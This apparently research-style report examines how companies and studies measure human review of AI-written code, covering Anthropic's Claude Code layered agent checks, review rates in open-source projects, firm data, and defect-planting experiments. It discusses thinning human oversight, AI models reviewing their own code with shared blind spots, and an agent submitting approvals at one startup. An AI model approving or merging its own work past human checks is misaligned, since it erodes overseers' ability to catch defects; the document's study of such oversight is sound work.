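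Outsiders could check such ratings if companies let them see enough evidence and publish enough of it. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics like these. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

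### What Anthropic means by human review

Anthropic has described its own review in several ways that are hard to reconcile. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all the company's code, while engineers keep "final approval". Claude Tag lets staff give Claude work through the chat program Slack. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a narrower role for people. They used to review everything, but now Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review where their expertise in the subject is important.

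Cat Wu of the Claude Code team set a much higher standard in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, saying that engineers still have to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now. Yet by July 2026, Claude Tag was landing 65% of the team's product engineering changes, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). In October the team wrote that some changes need no human approval.

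These accounts range from understanding every line to no human approval, so "human review" in an Anthropic report could mean very different things unless the report defines it. The accounts may describe different teams or different months, and a company can change its practice quickly.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a tool that sends a team of agents to examine each code change. Customers had told the company that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. The share of Anthropic's own changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it adopted the tool to 54% afterwards. Agents can write those comments, so the increase doesn't show that people read the changes more closely.

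### The Claude Code team's layers of checks

The team's October post gives more detail than the headline figures about how a code change is handled. Most review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and uses a tool that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reads the change without the history of the session that produced it.

Once the pull request is open, it has to pass a further set of automated tests. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and the findings they confirm go to the author in order of severity. A separate review checks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

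A classifier then decides, based on the risk of the change, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always require a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (Paddo, 2026), a software developer's response to the post, lists billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control the tests among these parts. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

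Before the merge, the checks run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's employees then use the new feature before it gradually reaches customers. If something breaks, engineers can turn the feature off quickly with a switch, fix the code or roll the change back.

The agents can also create work for each other. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that an AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

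The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop. That person can be the author, so a change could meet this goal without anyone else looking at it. The team tracks its progress by the number of human approvals per change, the number of human comments, and how long each change waits for a person. Under Metric #9, a fall in human review would be a possible warning sign, but the team is aiming for less human review, provided that rollbacks and incidents don't increase.

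### The case for judging review by its outcomes

Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise proxy. They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, is best able to catch it, partly because of the volume of changes. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The Claude Code team faces similar pressure and considers line-by-line human review extremely difficult, if not impossible, at that pace.

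They also guard against teams simply skipping review by including in human time both the hours people spend reading code and the hours they spend repairing what bad code breaks. If the team reads less and rollbacks or incidents rise, it has only moved work from review to repair.

This is a good argument against relying on review coverage. Company B in the earlier calculation reached 100% coverage by glancing at every change, and let 80 of 100 defects through. Glancing takes little effort and raises coverage, but it does little to prevent rollbacks. Outcome measures also treat all checks equally, so a test that catches more bugs than a tired engineer improves the results more.

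The team's results fit the argument. From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled while the share rolled back fell by more than 40%. But the share may also have fallen because better models wrote better code, or because agents split the same work into smaller changes, each less likely to fail. The post appeared on 15 October, so if the team counted every rollback up to the time of writing, changes from late September had only about two weeks to be rolled back, while changes from June had more than three months, and the choice of observation window can reverse a comparison.

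A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, and both affect users. If merged changes had doubled and the share rolled back had fallen by 40%, the team would have rolled back 20% more changes than before.

Meta judges its automated review by similar outcomes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that scores the risk of each change, has an AI system review the less risky ones, and merges those that pass. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes that went through it had a third of the rollback rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

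The system selects low-risk changes for automated review, and these would probably have caused fewer problems under any kind of review. Those ratios are therefore good evidence that Meta can tell which changes are safe to automate, but not that automated review works better than human review. Randomly assigning changes to human or automated review would show whether people catch more defects in the same kind of changes.

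Anthropic's estimate about past incidents avoids one problem with rollbacks, because it starts from bugs that are known to have caused harm. All of them got past the checks in place at the time, and Anthropic says that Claude would have caught about a third. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but poor evidence for removing human reviewers, since the sample contains none of the bugs they caught. A fair comparison would also need data on the bugs that the AI reviewer misses and the share of those that engineers would find.

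### What rollbacks and incidents miss

The outcomes of a code change become known late, and a company can count only the ones it notices. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of a Claude Code bug that it fixed in April 2026. The faulty changes had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. The bug was hard to reproduce and appeared only in an unusual situation, when a user returned to an old session. During that time, a dashboard of rollbacks would have counted the changes as successes.

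Anthropic later tested whether its AI reviewer could have caught the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but the previous model, Opus 4.6, did not. An estimate like "a third of the bugs" therefore depends on which model the company uses and how much of the surrounding code that model can access.

All the automated reviewers in the Claude Code process are versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots. Paddo argues that votes from the same model aren't independent, and tested this in a different set of projects. A model from another company reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, 51 times in all. In 45 of those reviews it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

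The numbers are rough, as Paddo acknowledges. The 29 reviews covered about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of a single pull request. Some bugs entered the code between the first review and the second, and Claude had reviewed at medium effort. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. Still, if a second model had not checked the code, some of these bugs might have stayed there for months without causing a rollback, and an outcome measure would have counted Claude's review as a success.

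In AI R&D, some errors may never cause a rollback. If an agent makes a mistake when comparing two training methods, the company may adopt the worse one. Its model will still work, only less well than it could have, so nobody has a reason to look for the error as they would after a crash. Rollbacks are a better measure of defects in a product with many users, such as Claude Code, than in research code that a few people run once.

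Rollbacks also don't directly measure whether review builds a shared understanding of the code, which Osmani, Lunt and Wang name as its other purpose. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Wu wanted engineers to understand every line so they could prevent unknown security flaws and respond quickly to incidents. A team that had lost this understanding could have a low rollback rate for months and discover the loss only when something broke that its agents couldn't fix.

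## What code repositories, work records and surveys show about review

Few outsiders can see how the leading AI companies review their internal code. Researchers have instead studied public repositories, where anyone can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote, examined the work records of ordinary software firms, and surveyed engineers. Several of these studies report the share of changes that a person reviewed, which the companies' headline figures leave out, but they define review differently.

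### Review rates in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined public GitHub repositories from 224 organisations. They included every public repository from 179 prominent AI developers, but only those devoted to AI from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. These projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes a quarter. The study covers October 2025 to June 2026 and uses the first quarter of 2024 as a baseline because its methods detected no AI-written changes in that quarter.

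The review rate is the share of merged changes that received at least one formal review from a person other than the author. Reviews by bots don't count, and changes that authors merged themselves stay in the denominator. Only reviews and merges within eight weeks of a change's creation count, so recent changes have had as long to collect reviews as old ones. An approval without comments counts as a formal review on GitHub, so the rate doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were.

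For changes without detected AI use, the review rate stayed at roughly 80% throughout, about the same as in early 2024. For changes with detected AI use, it was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These figures pool all the changes, so a project that merges thousands of them has a large influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 71% with detected AI use and 79% without, while the contributor-weighted rates were both 78%.

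The gap therefore comes largely from projects where relatively few people merge many AI-written changes. The weighted figure better shows how a typical contributor's team treats AI-written code. The pooled figure is more useful for counting escaped defects, because a defect does the same damage however many contributors the project has.

Bodkin and colleagues also examine 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter. They identified these accounts by volume alone and don't assume that the accounts used AI. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the fall came from new projects entering the data.

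The overall review rate in the study's monthly data fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet accounts, it was 77% at both dates. The overall rate fell because fleet accounts became a much larger part of the total and people reviewed a smaller share of their changes. An AI company could likewise report a steady figure for "human review coverage" by excluding its automated accounts.

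### Comments per thousand lines

As a rough measure of attention, Bodkin and colleagues use the number of comments human reviewers leave on specific lines of code, per thousand lines added or deleted. They include only merged changes that a person reviewed. For each change, they count at most 20 comments per reviewer and 20,000 lines. They exclude general remarks in a review's summary but include lines in automatically generated files.

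Reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

Larger changes can lower the rate even if reviewers pay each change as much attention as before. A reviewer who leaves two comments on a 400-line change produces a rate of 5 per thousand lines. If the next change has 800 lines and the same reviewer spends the same hour on it and again leaves two comments, the rate is 2.5. The study's monthly data make it possible to separate the two effects:

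| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by about a quarter, much less than the headline rates, which fell mostly because changes got larger. Reviewers left as many comments on an AI-written change as on any other, and the AI rate is lower only because those changes are longer.

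Attention per line probably fell. This matters less if the extra lines are generated files or repetitive tests, which need little reading, than if they are training code, where 400 more lines might need a lot. Comments per change could also have fallen for harmless reasons, such as an AI reviewer pointing out the mistakes first or the code containing fewer of them. Only 20–26% of changes outside the fleet accounts had any inline comment from a person, so these averages depend on a minority of reviews.

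### Longer reviews at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. After firms adopted AI coding agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compare how each firm changed after adopting AI tools with how firms that adopted later, or not at all, changed over the same period. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes fixed differences between firms and trends that affect all of them.

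The design assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. But if a firm rewrote its review rules in the month it bought the agents, the effect of the new rules would be counted as an effect of the agents.

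Agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Yet Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of tasks or projects firms finished, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. They conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

Part of the disagreement with Bodkin and colleagues arises because one study counts comments per line and the other counts them per review. The difference in units can't explain all of it, because comments per change also fell in the open-source projects, though only by a quarter. At Chen and Stratton's firms, changes seem to have grown by only about 6% (1.30/1.23), so any larger rise in comments per review would also have raised comments per line.

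The studies also make different comparisons. Bodkin and colleagues track public projects over time, whereas Chen and Stratton measure how adopters diverge from other firms, so their estimates would not show a decline in commenting common to all firms. Such a decline is possible, since comments per change in the open-source data fell just as far where the researchers detected no AI use, though some of those changes probably involved AI as well. Reviewers could be commenting less everywhere while agents raise the number of comments relative to firms without them. Neither study tests this. Public AI projects and commercial software firms also differ enough that both results could be right without any shared trend.

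### Both patterns at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged changes within a year. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

After the target was in place, changes that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. These comparisons are between changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The results agree with Chen and Stratton on comments and time but not on revisions, since AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than others. The wider evidence on revisions is also mixed.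 *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.

Across the company as a whole, though, human review became thinner. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of all changes with | Before | By 2026 |
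|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comments. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for writing comments, and to have approved the rest without any.

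The company could truthfully report that AI-written changes get more human comments than other changes, and also that the share of changes with a human comment had almost halved. It could report "review coverage" as 84%, 68% or 21%, depending on whether it counted AI reviews and silent approvals.

### Whether fewer comments lead to more defects

Some older evidence suggests that participation in review matters, not only coverage. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied both in the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK (*The impact of code review coverage and code review participation on software quality*, 2014). Bodkin and colleagues cite the study as finding that participation predicts how many defects are found after release. If that still holds, the fall from 39% to 21% at He and colleagues' company should be more worrying than the fall from 89% to 68%, because a silent approval involves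 no visible participation.

So far the company's records don't show the damage. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss many defects and that the share of reverts shrinks automatically when the total number of changes grows. The AI reviewers may also have caught defects that people no longer looked for.

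The 2014 result is a correlation from projects in which people wrote both the code and the comments. Teams that discuss changes at length may also test more or know their code better, and either could explain the lower number of defects. The correlation is a reason to record participation separately from coverage, but a company in 2026 can't use it to predict how many defects to expect if human comments fall by half.

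### Who counts as a reviewer

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and visible participation by a person for only 16%. Bodkin and colleagues found review rates of 70% or more, but they studied different projects and counted silent approvals as reviews, whereas the study of AI-written changes treats a change without comments as unreviewed. Figures from He and colleagues' company show that counting silent approvals can by itself more than triple a review rate.

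The gap between AI and human authors almost disappears within projects that had both, where people visibly took part in 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones. But 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. People may give such instructions after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at an error message. The remaining comments include remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because the researchers couldn't reliably separate these from substantive criticism.

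*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agent-written changes in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of those that merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the level for human-written changes. This suggests that projects first trusted agents too readily, then began to treat their work like anyone else's. Agarwal and colleagues note that a study by Yu and colleagues points the other way, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. The two findings could both be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer does less.

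Their most useful result concerns the person who gave the agent its task, who often reviews the finished change. Nobody else examined 40% of agent-written changes. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if this person counts as a reviewer, but less often if the person counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, since someone who wrote two sentences of instructions may well read the code with fresh eyes but may also share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. An AI company could therefore reverse its own comparison by changing this definition. The question matters at Anthropic, where the Claude Code team would accept the author as the only human in the loop.

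Comment counts also differ between studies. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written changes than of human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments, on average, than on human-written changes for four of the five agents. Changes by the fifth, OpenAI's Codex, drew significantly fewer comments than those by the other agents. This may help explain the disagreement, because an average depends on which agents are common in the sample. Agents may also have written many of the comments. In the projects with both human and agent authors, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written changes.

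### What digital traces miss

A repository records actions such as approving, commenting and merging, but not reading. If an engineer spends an hour reading a change and approves it without comment, the record looks the same as if they had approved it unread. At the company He and colleagues studied, half of all changes were approved without comment, and these could be any mixture of read and unread changes. Manji examined approval records at the startup Bashi AI, where an agent had submitted some of the approvals.

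Engineers also examine code outside pull requests, and a study of pull requests doesn't capture that work. An engineer who watches an agent work, rejects its first two attempts and corrects the third may have no comments left to make once the change is open for review. Giving feedback earlier in this way would lower the comment rate even if the engineer paid more attention than before.

Timing data are hard to interpret for a similar reason. He et al. measure the time from the first human review to the merge, which includes nights, meetings and days when the change sat in a queue. A 20% increase in that time might mean that people read more carefully or that they were busier, and the researchers see it as a sign of overload.

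Undetected AI use makes any comparison between AI-written and human-written code less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues identify AI use by the notes that tools add to the code's history, the accounts of known agents, and the names that some tools give to their branches (working copies of the code). By these signs, 17% of changes in the second quarter of 2026 involved AI. They call this a minimum. The command-line version of Codex leaves no such note by default, and a common way of tidying up a change before merging erases the notes that other tools leave.

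The missed cases end up in the "non-AI" group and make the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI wrote half of 1,000 changes and researchers detect 170 of those 500. If people review 70% of AI-written changes and 85% of the rest, the true gap is 15 points. But the "non-AI" group now contains 330 AI-written changes, which lowers its review rate to 79%, so the researchers see a gap of 9 points. The error could also go the other way if teams that leave AI markers in place are more careful about review in general.

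Companies have better records of their own AI use, but those aren't complete either. At He and colleagues' company, the usage logs of two coding tools showed no AI use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one AI-written change, according to the company's own labels.

Bodkin and colleagues write that stable figures aren't evidence that engineers understand the code, and that falling figures don't prove they have stopped understanding it. They suggest that companies also analyse the transcripts of engineers' sessions with agents, to see how often and for how long people inspect the output, and whether they ask questions about it. Most of these measures are untried. They would capture some of the attention that pull requests don't record, though an engineer can have a file open without paying attention to it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question the engineers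 to get direct evidence of understanding.

### What engineers say about their reviews

In a survey, researchers can ask people directly about reading and understanding, but they have to rely on people's accounts of themselves. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from findings that human reviewers can't keep up, so the results on overload deserve some caution.

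In the survey, 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. If most organisations don't use "review" consistently internally, an organisation-wide figure combines different activities even before anyone compares it with a competitor's.

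The answers also show that "manual review" can cover different levels of scrutiny. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% of them said both that developers manually review most or all of the code and that they themselves don't understand every detail. These answers may be consistent, because many engineers now seem to think of reviewing a change as working out what it is for.

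Some of the survey answers fit the work records. Since their organisations adopted AI, 38% of respondents said review had slowed down and 25% said it had sped up, while 67% said pull requests had grown. In addition, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. This last finding matters for any report that breaks defects down by review depth, because the comparison depends on somebody being able to tell risky changes from routine ones beforehand.

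CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review need human review of their work until their record improves. Few organisations in the survey could run such a system, because only 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects. 24% said they track no measures of code review.

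## Experiments on how thoroughly reviewers find defects

Work records show what reviewers did but not what they missed. Researchers can measure that by planting faults in the code.

### Silent faults in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

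Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Six people fixed both of theirs, sixteen fixed one and fourteen fixed none. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to subtract refunds from a member's bill and ignored them instead. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got:

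| What participants did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the mandatory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in other ways. A company that counted any extra check as human review could report 92% coverage for this work (65 of 71), although people fixed only 39% of the defects.

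Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that reading more slowly finds more defects. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 when rating how confident they were that the code met every requirement.

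### Whether the person who prompted the agent is a good reviewer

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people know code they have produced with AI. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one small program themselves and produced another with an AI chatbot. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third.

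| | Own code | Code made with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People who had used the chatbot found more faults in its code than in unfamiliar code, and found them faster. This supports counting the person who prompted an agent as a reviewer, but only for some kinds of defect. The researchers added the faults afterwards, so participants could compare the altered code with what they remembered. Participants said memory helped them find about a third of the faults they found in the chatbot's code. If an agent misunderstands a task from the start, its user has no correct version to remember. Ten participants also admitted they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially before handing it in.

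### Instructions, time and accountability

One sentence of instruction can help reviewers find defects more than years of experience can. *Less is More* (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change with two planted security flaws. The first flaw wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and the second protected passwords with an algorithm known to be weak. Of 33 developers who received no instructions about security, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 the second. Developers who also received a security checklist did about as well as those who received only the instruction.

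*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Several developers missed an easy flaw, but many could find it once they knew the change contained one. So engineers at two companies could read code equally closely and still catch very different shares of security flaws, if only one company asks its engineers to look for them.

Checklists don't reliably help with ordinary defects either. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of defects, and reviewers who used their own methods found about 43%.

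Attention also varies within a single review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how well people check it.

Companies can easily log review time, but a longer review isn't necessarily more thorough. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at these sections for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far reviewers' eyes jumped between points, and this distance didn't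 change. The experiment didn't test whether the extra time helped reviewers find defects.

Measuring defects found per hour would be worse, because rushing can raise that number. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment on manual testing in which people under time pressure found fewer defects overall but more per unit of time.

Naming an engineer as responsible for an agent's change may do little to make that engineer check it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, had students and airline pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but people who feel accountable may be more careful anyway. In a fuller report on pilots in 1998,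 the same researchers found that imposing accountability from outside made no significant difference.

### Reviewing with help from AI

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in twelve small programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of them. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others from a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4. In both cases, the developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems.

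ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from those reviews found few others. They concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Current models find more problems, but their users may still look mainly at the lines the AI comments on. If so, the catch rate of "AI-assisted human review" would be close to that of the AI alone. The researchers suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

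In a third condition, developers received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. They usually kept all of these problems in their final reviews but saved no time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

Newer AI reviewers can do very well at catching planted bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted about 1% of faulty programs. They also rejected 16% of correct programs when asked to explain each problem and propose a fix. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, the reviewers would reject nearly all 10 and about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so most of the rejections would be false alarms. Someone has to check these, and a catch rate alone doesn't account for that work.

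The score also depends on which bugs the researchers choose. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with one bug each. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated values between known points by the wrong method. In all five runs, the AI criticised an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct.

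People who rely on AI may also learn less of what they need for reviewing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors and smallest on questions about reading code.

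Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who delegated the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or only asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. Each subgroup had two to seven members, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people in them. The experiment tested what people learned in about half an hour, so it is more relevant to new staff reviewing an unfamiliar system that agents wrote than to experienced engineers reviewing code they already know.

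### Changes that pass tests but aren't fit to merge

Unlike the number of planted faults, the number of defects in ordinary AI-written code depends on the standard used to judge the code. In August 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's solutions passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

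Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. One had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other quality problems. The defect rate for these four is therefore 0% by the tests, 25% if only faults in the core function count, and 100% by the standard for merging. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one fit to merge. Both projects have unusually high standards, and a team writing disposable research code might have accepted the three that worked.

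In METR's follow-up (2026), four maintainers who decide what to merge into three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included code that didn't solve the problem, code that broke something else, and poor style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't describe current agents. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

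To make the adjustment, METR slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated most of these changes as nearly ready, which suggests that many of the rejections were judgements about finishing touches. Project standards may also have changed since the original merges, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual tests. Even so, if a company reported "changes unfit to merge" as its defect rate, much of the figure could reflect who reviewed the changes and when.

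Tests can also be stricter than the task requires. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a project's own code changes often check for one particular solution, so a correct alternative can fail.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two engineers each sort the same 100 review comments into those that describe a defect and those that don't:

| | Second engineer: defect | Second engineer: not a defect |
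|---|---|---|
| First engineer: defect | 8 | 12 |
| First engineer: not a defect | 12 | 68 |

They agree on 76 of the 100 comments. But each calls only 20% of the comments defects, so they would often agree by luck. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would both have said "defect" for 4% of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and "not a defect" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

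kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Both engineers would report 20 defects but agree on only 8, so matching totals from two companies don't show that the companies use the same definition.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when defects are rare. If each engineer had labelled only 5 comments as defects, with 2 in common, they would have agreed on 94% of comments, but kappa would have been just 0.37.

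Tufano and colleagues asked two developers to rate problems from their experiment on a three-point severity scale. The developers gave opposite ratings to only 5% of the problems, but their weighted kappa, which counts a one-point difference as partial agreement, was 0.315. A report that breaks defects down by severity would depend on judgements like these.

Clear categories can help reviewers agree. Two researchers on Dissanayake's team used a shared codebook to classify participants' messages by what they asked the agent to do, and they agreed 75% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.632. However, sorting messages may be easier than judging severity.

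### Errors in scientific papers

AI R&D also produces analyses and conclusions, and reviewers of scientific papers often miss serious errors in such work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent papers with nine planted major errors each to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, and short training courses improved this only slightly.

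Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent a paper with eight planted weaknesses to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. These reviewers commented on an average of two weaknesses; 16% identified none and 10% identified four or more. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to the number of weaknesses they found. Accountability imposed from outside also had little effect in the pilot study.

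Reviewers may notice a weakness and not think it worth mentioning, so these figures could understate what they saw. But editors, like companies that count recorded defects, can act only on what reviewers write down.

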